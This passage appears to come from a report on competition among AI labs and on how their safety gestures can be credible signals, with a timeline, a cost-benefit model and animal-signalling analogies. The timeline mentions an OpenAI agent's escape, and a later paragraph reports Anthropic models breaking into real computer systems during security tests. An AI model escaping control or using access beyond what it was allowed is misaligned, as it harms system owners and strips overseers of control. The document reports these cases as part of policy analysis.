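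| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models | Shared interest in better tests, and reputation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise on risk | Expected behaviour of rivals |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused its most advanced training and testing | Its own agent's escape |

The strongest evidence of a race effect concerns testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models, and linked the change to competition. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised safety framework, with the competitor clause, shortly afterwards. Shorter testing can also have an innocent explanation. When OpenAI announced the framework, it said that it was updating models more often and had built automated tests to keep up. Such tests may save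 time without reducing safety, but they cannot fully replace people who look for dangers the tests were not designed to detect.

None of these lapses is clearly linked to a hostile remark. Where competition seems to have mattered, companies were responding mainly to rivals' products and release dates. Anthropic's policy change comes closest to a response to what rivals said, because it rested on a forecast of how they would act. But Anthropic could have based that forecast on its rivals' rapid releases alone.

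Google and xAI may have tested their models but been slow to publish the reports. Rivals cannot easily tell whether a company skipped the tests or has yet to publish the results, so a late report can weaken trust even if the testing was sound.

Published reports can also mislead. In a separate review in November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. METR could make this judgment only because Anthropic had given it access, so the episode is evidence of both a flawed report and unusual openness.

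Companies have also published accounts of their own failures. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September 2026 in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It may have done so partly for fear of discovery, since the systems' owners could have found the break-ins themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, giving figures that a break-in would not have revealed: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

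Some progress on safety fits a company's commercial interests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, nearly three months before its target date. Better safeguards reduce the risk of misuse and also protect the company from scandal and lawsuits. Rivals can welcome such work, but it gives them little evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down if doing so hurt its business.

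### When a safety gesture pays for itself

Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its waiting period and Amodei's plan. The rise may have had other causes, and it does not show what Anthropic's leaders expected. But if investors reward a company for slowing down, a company that cared only about money might slow down too.

Let k be what a safety gesture costs, g what the company gains from customers, recruits and investors, and v the extra value that a careful company places on safety. A careless company makes the gesture if g is greater than k. The gesture therefore separates the two only if:

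g < k ≤ g + v

Suppose k is 6 and v is 3. If g is 4, the careful company would come out ahead by 1 by acting and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful one acts. If g rises to 8, both act, and an observer can't tell from that which is which.

Rosenstock compares such signals with those of animals. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle cannot leap that way. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have them too. A published set of ethical principles is more like the frog's colouring, even if the people who wrote it are honest.

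Rosenstock also applies Goodhart's law to signals. Under this rule, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If investors, customers or regulators began to reward companies for keeping perplexity above a certain level, companies would look for ways to become more capable without changing their perplexity score. Rosenstock recommends using a variety of measures, which would make this harder.

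Amodei wants safety to help companies compete, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top." He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition can spread good practices among companies whatever their motives, and a company has less reason to abandon a practice that brings it business. But companies may drop such a practice once it stops benefiting them, and nobody can tell in advance which ones would keep it.

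A company's restraint would be better evidence of its motives if it gained nothing from it. For example, the company could hold back a model that customers are waiting for while a rival releases its own, or keep to an agreed limit after a rival has exceeded it. It could also give up the right to redact unflattering findings and keep only the right to remove technical secrets, with an outside referee deciding what counts as a secret.

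Admitting a failure can also help sustain cooperation if it involves a sacrifice. In a model that Rosenstock describes, players who break off cooperation can send an apology. Cooperation can survive dishonest apologies if apologising requires a sacrifice or is hard to fake, the players meet often enough, and some of them are willing to take the first risk. A company would make such a sacrifice if it reported a dangerous incident before anyone else knew of it, stopped the work that had caused it and let outsiders confirm the repair.
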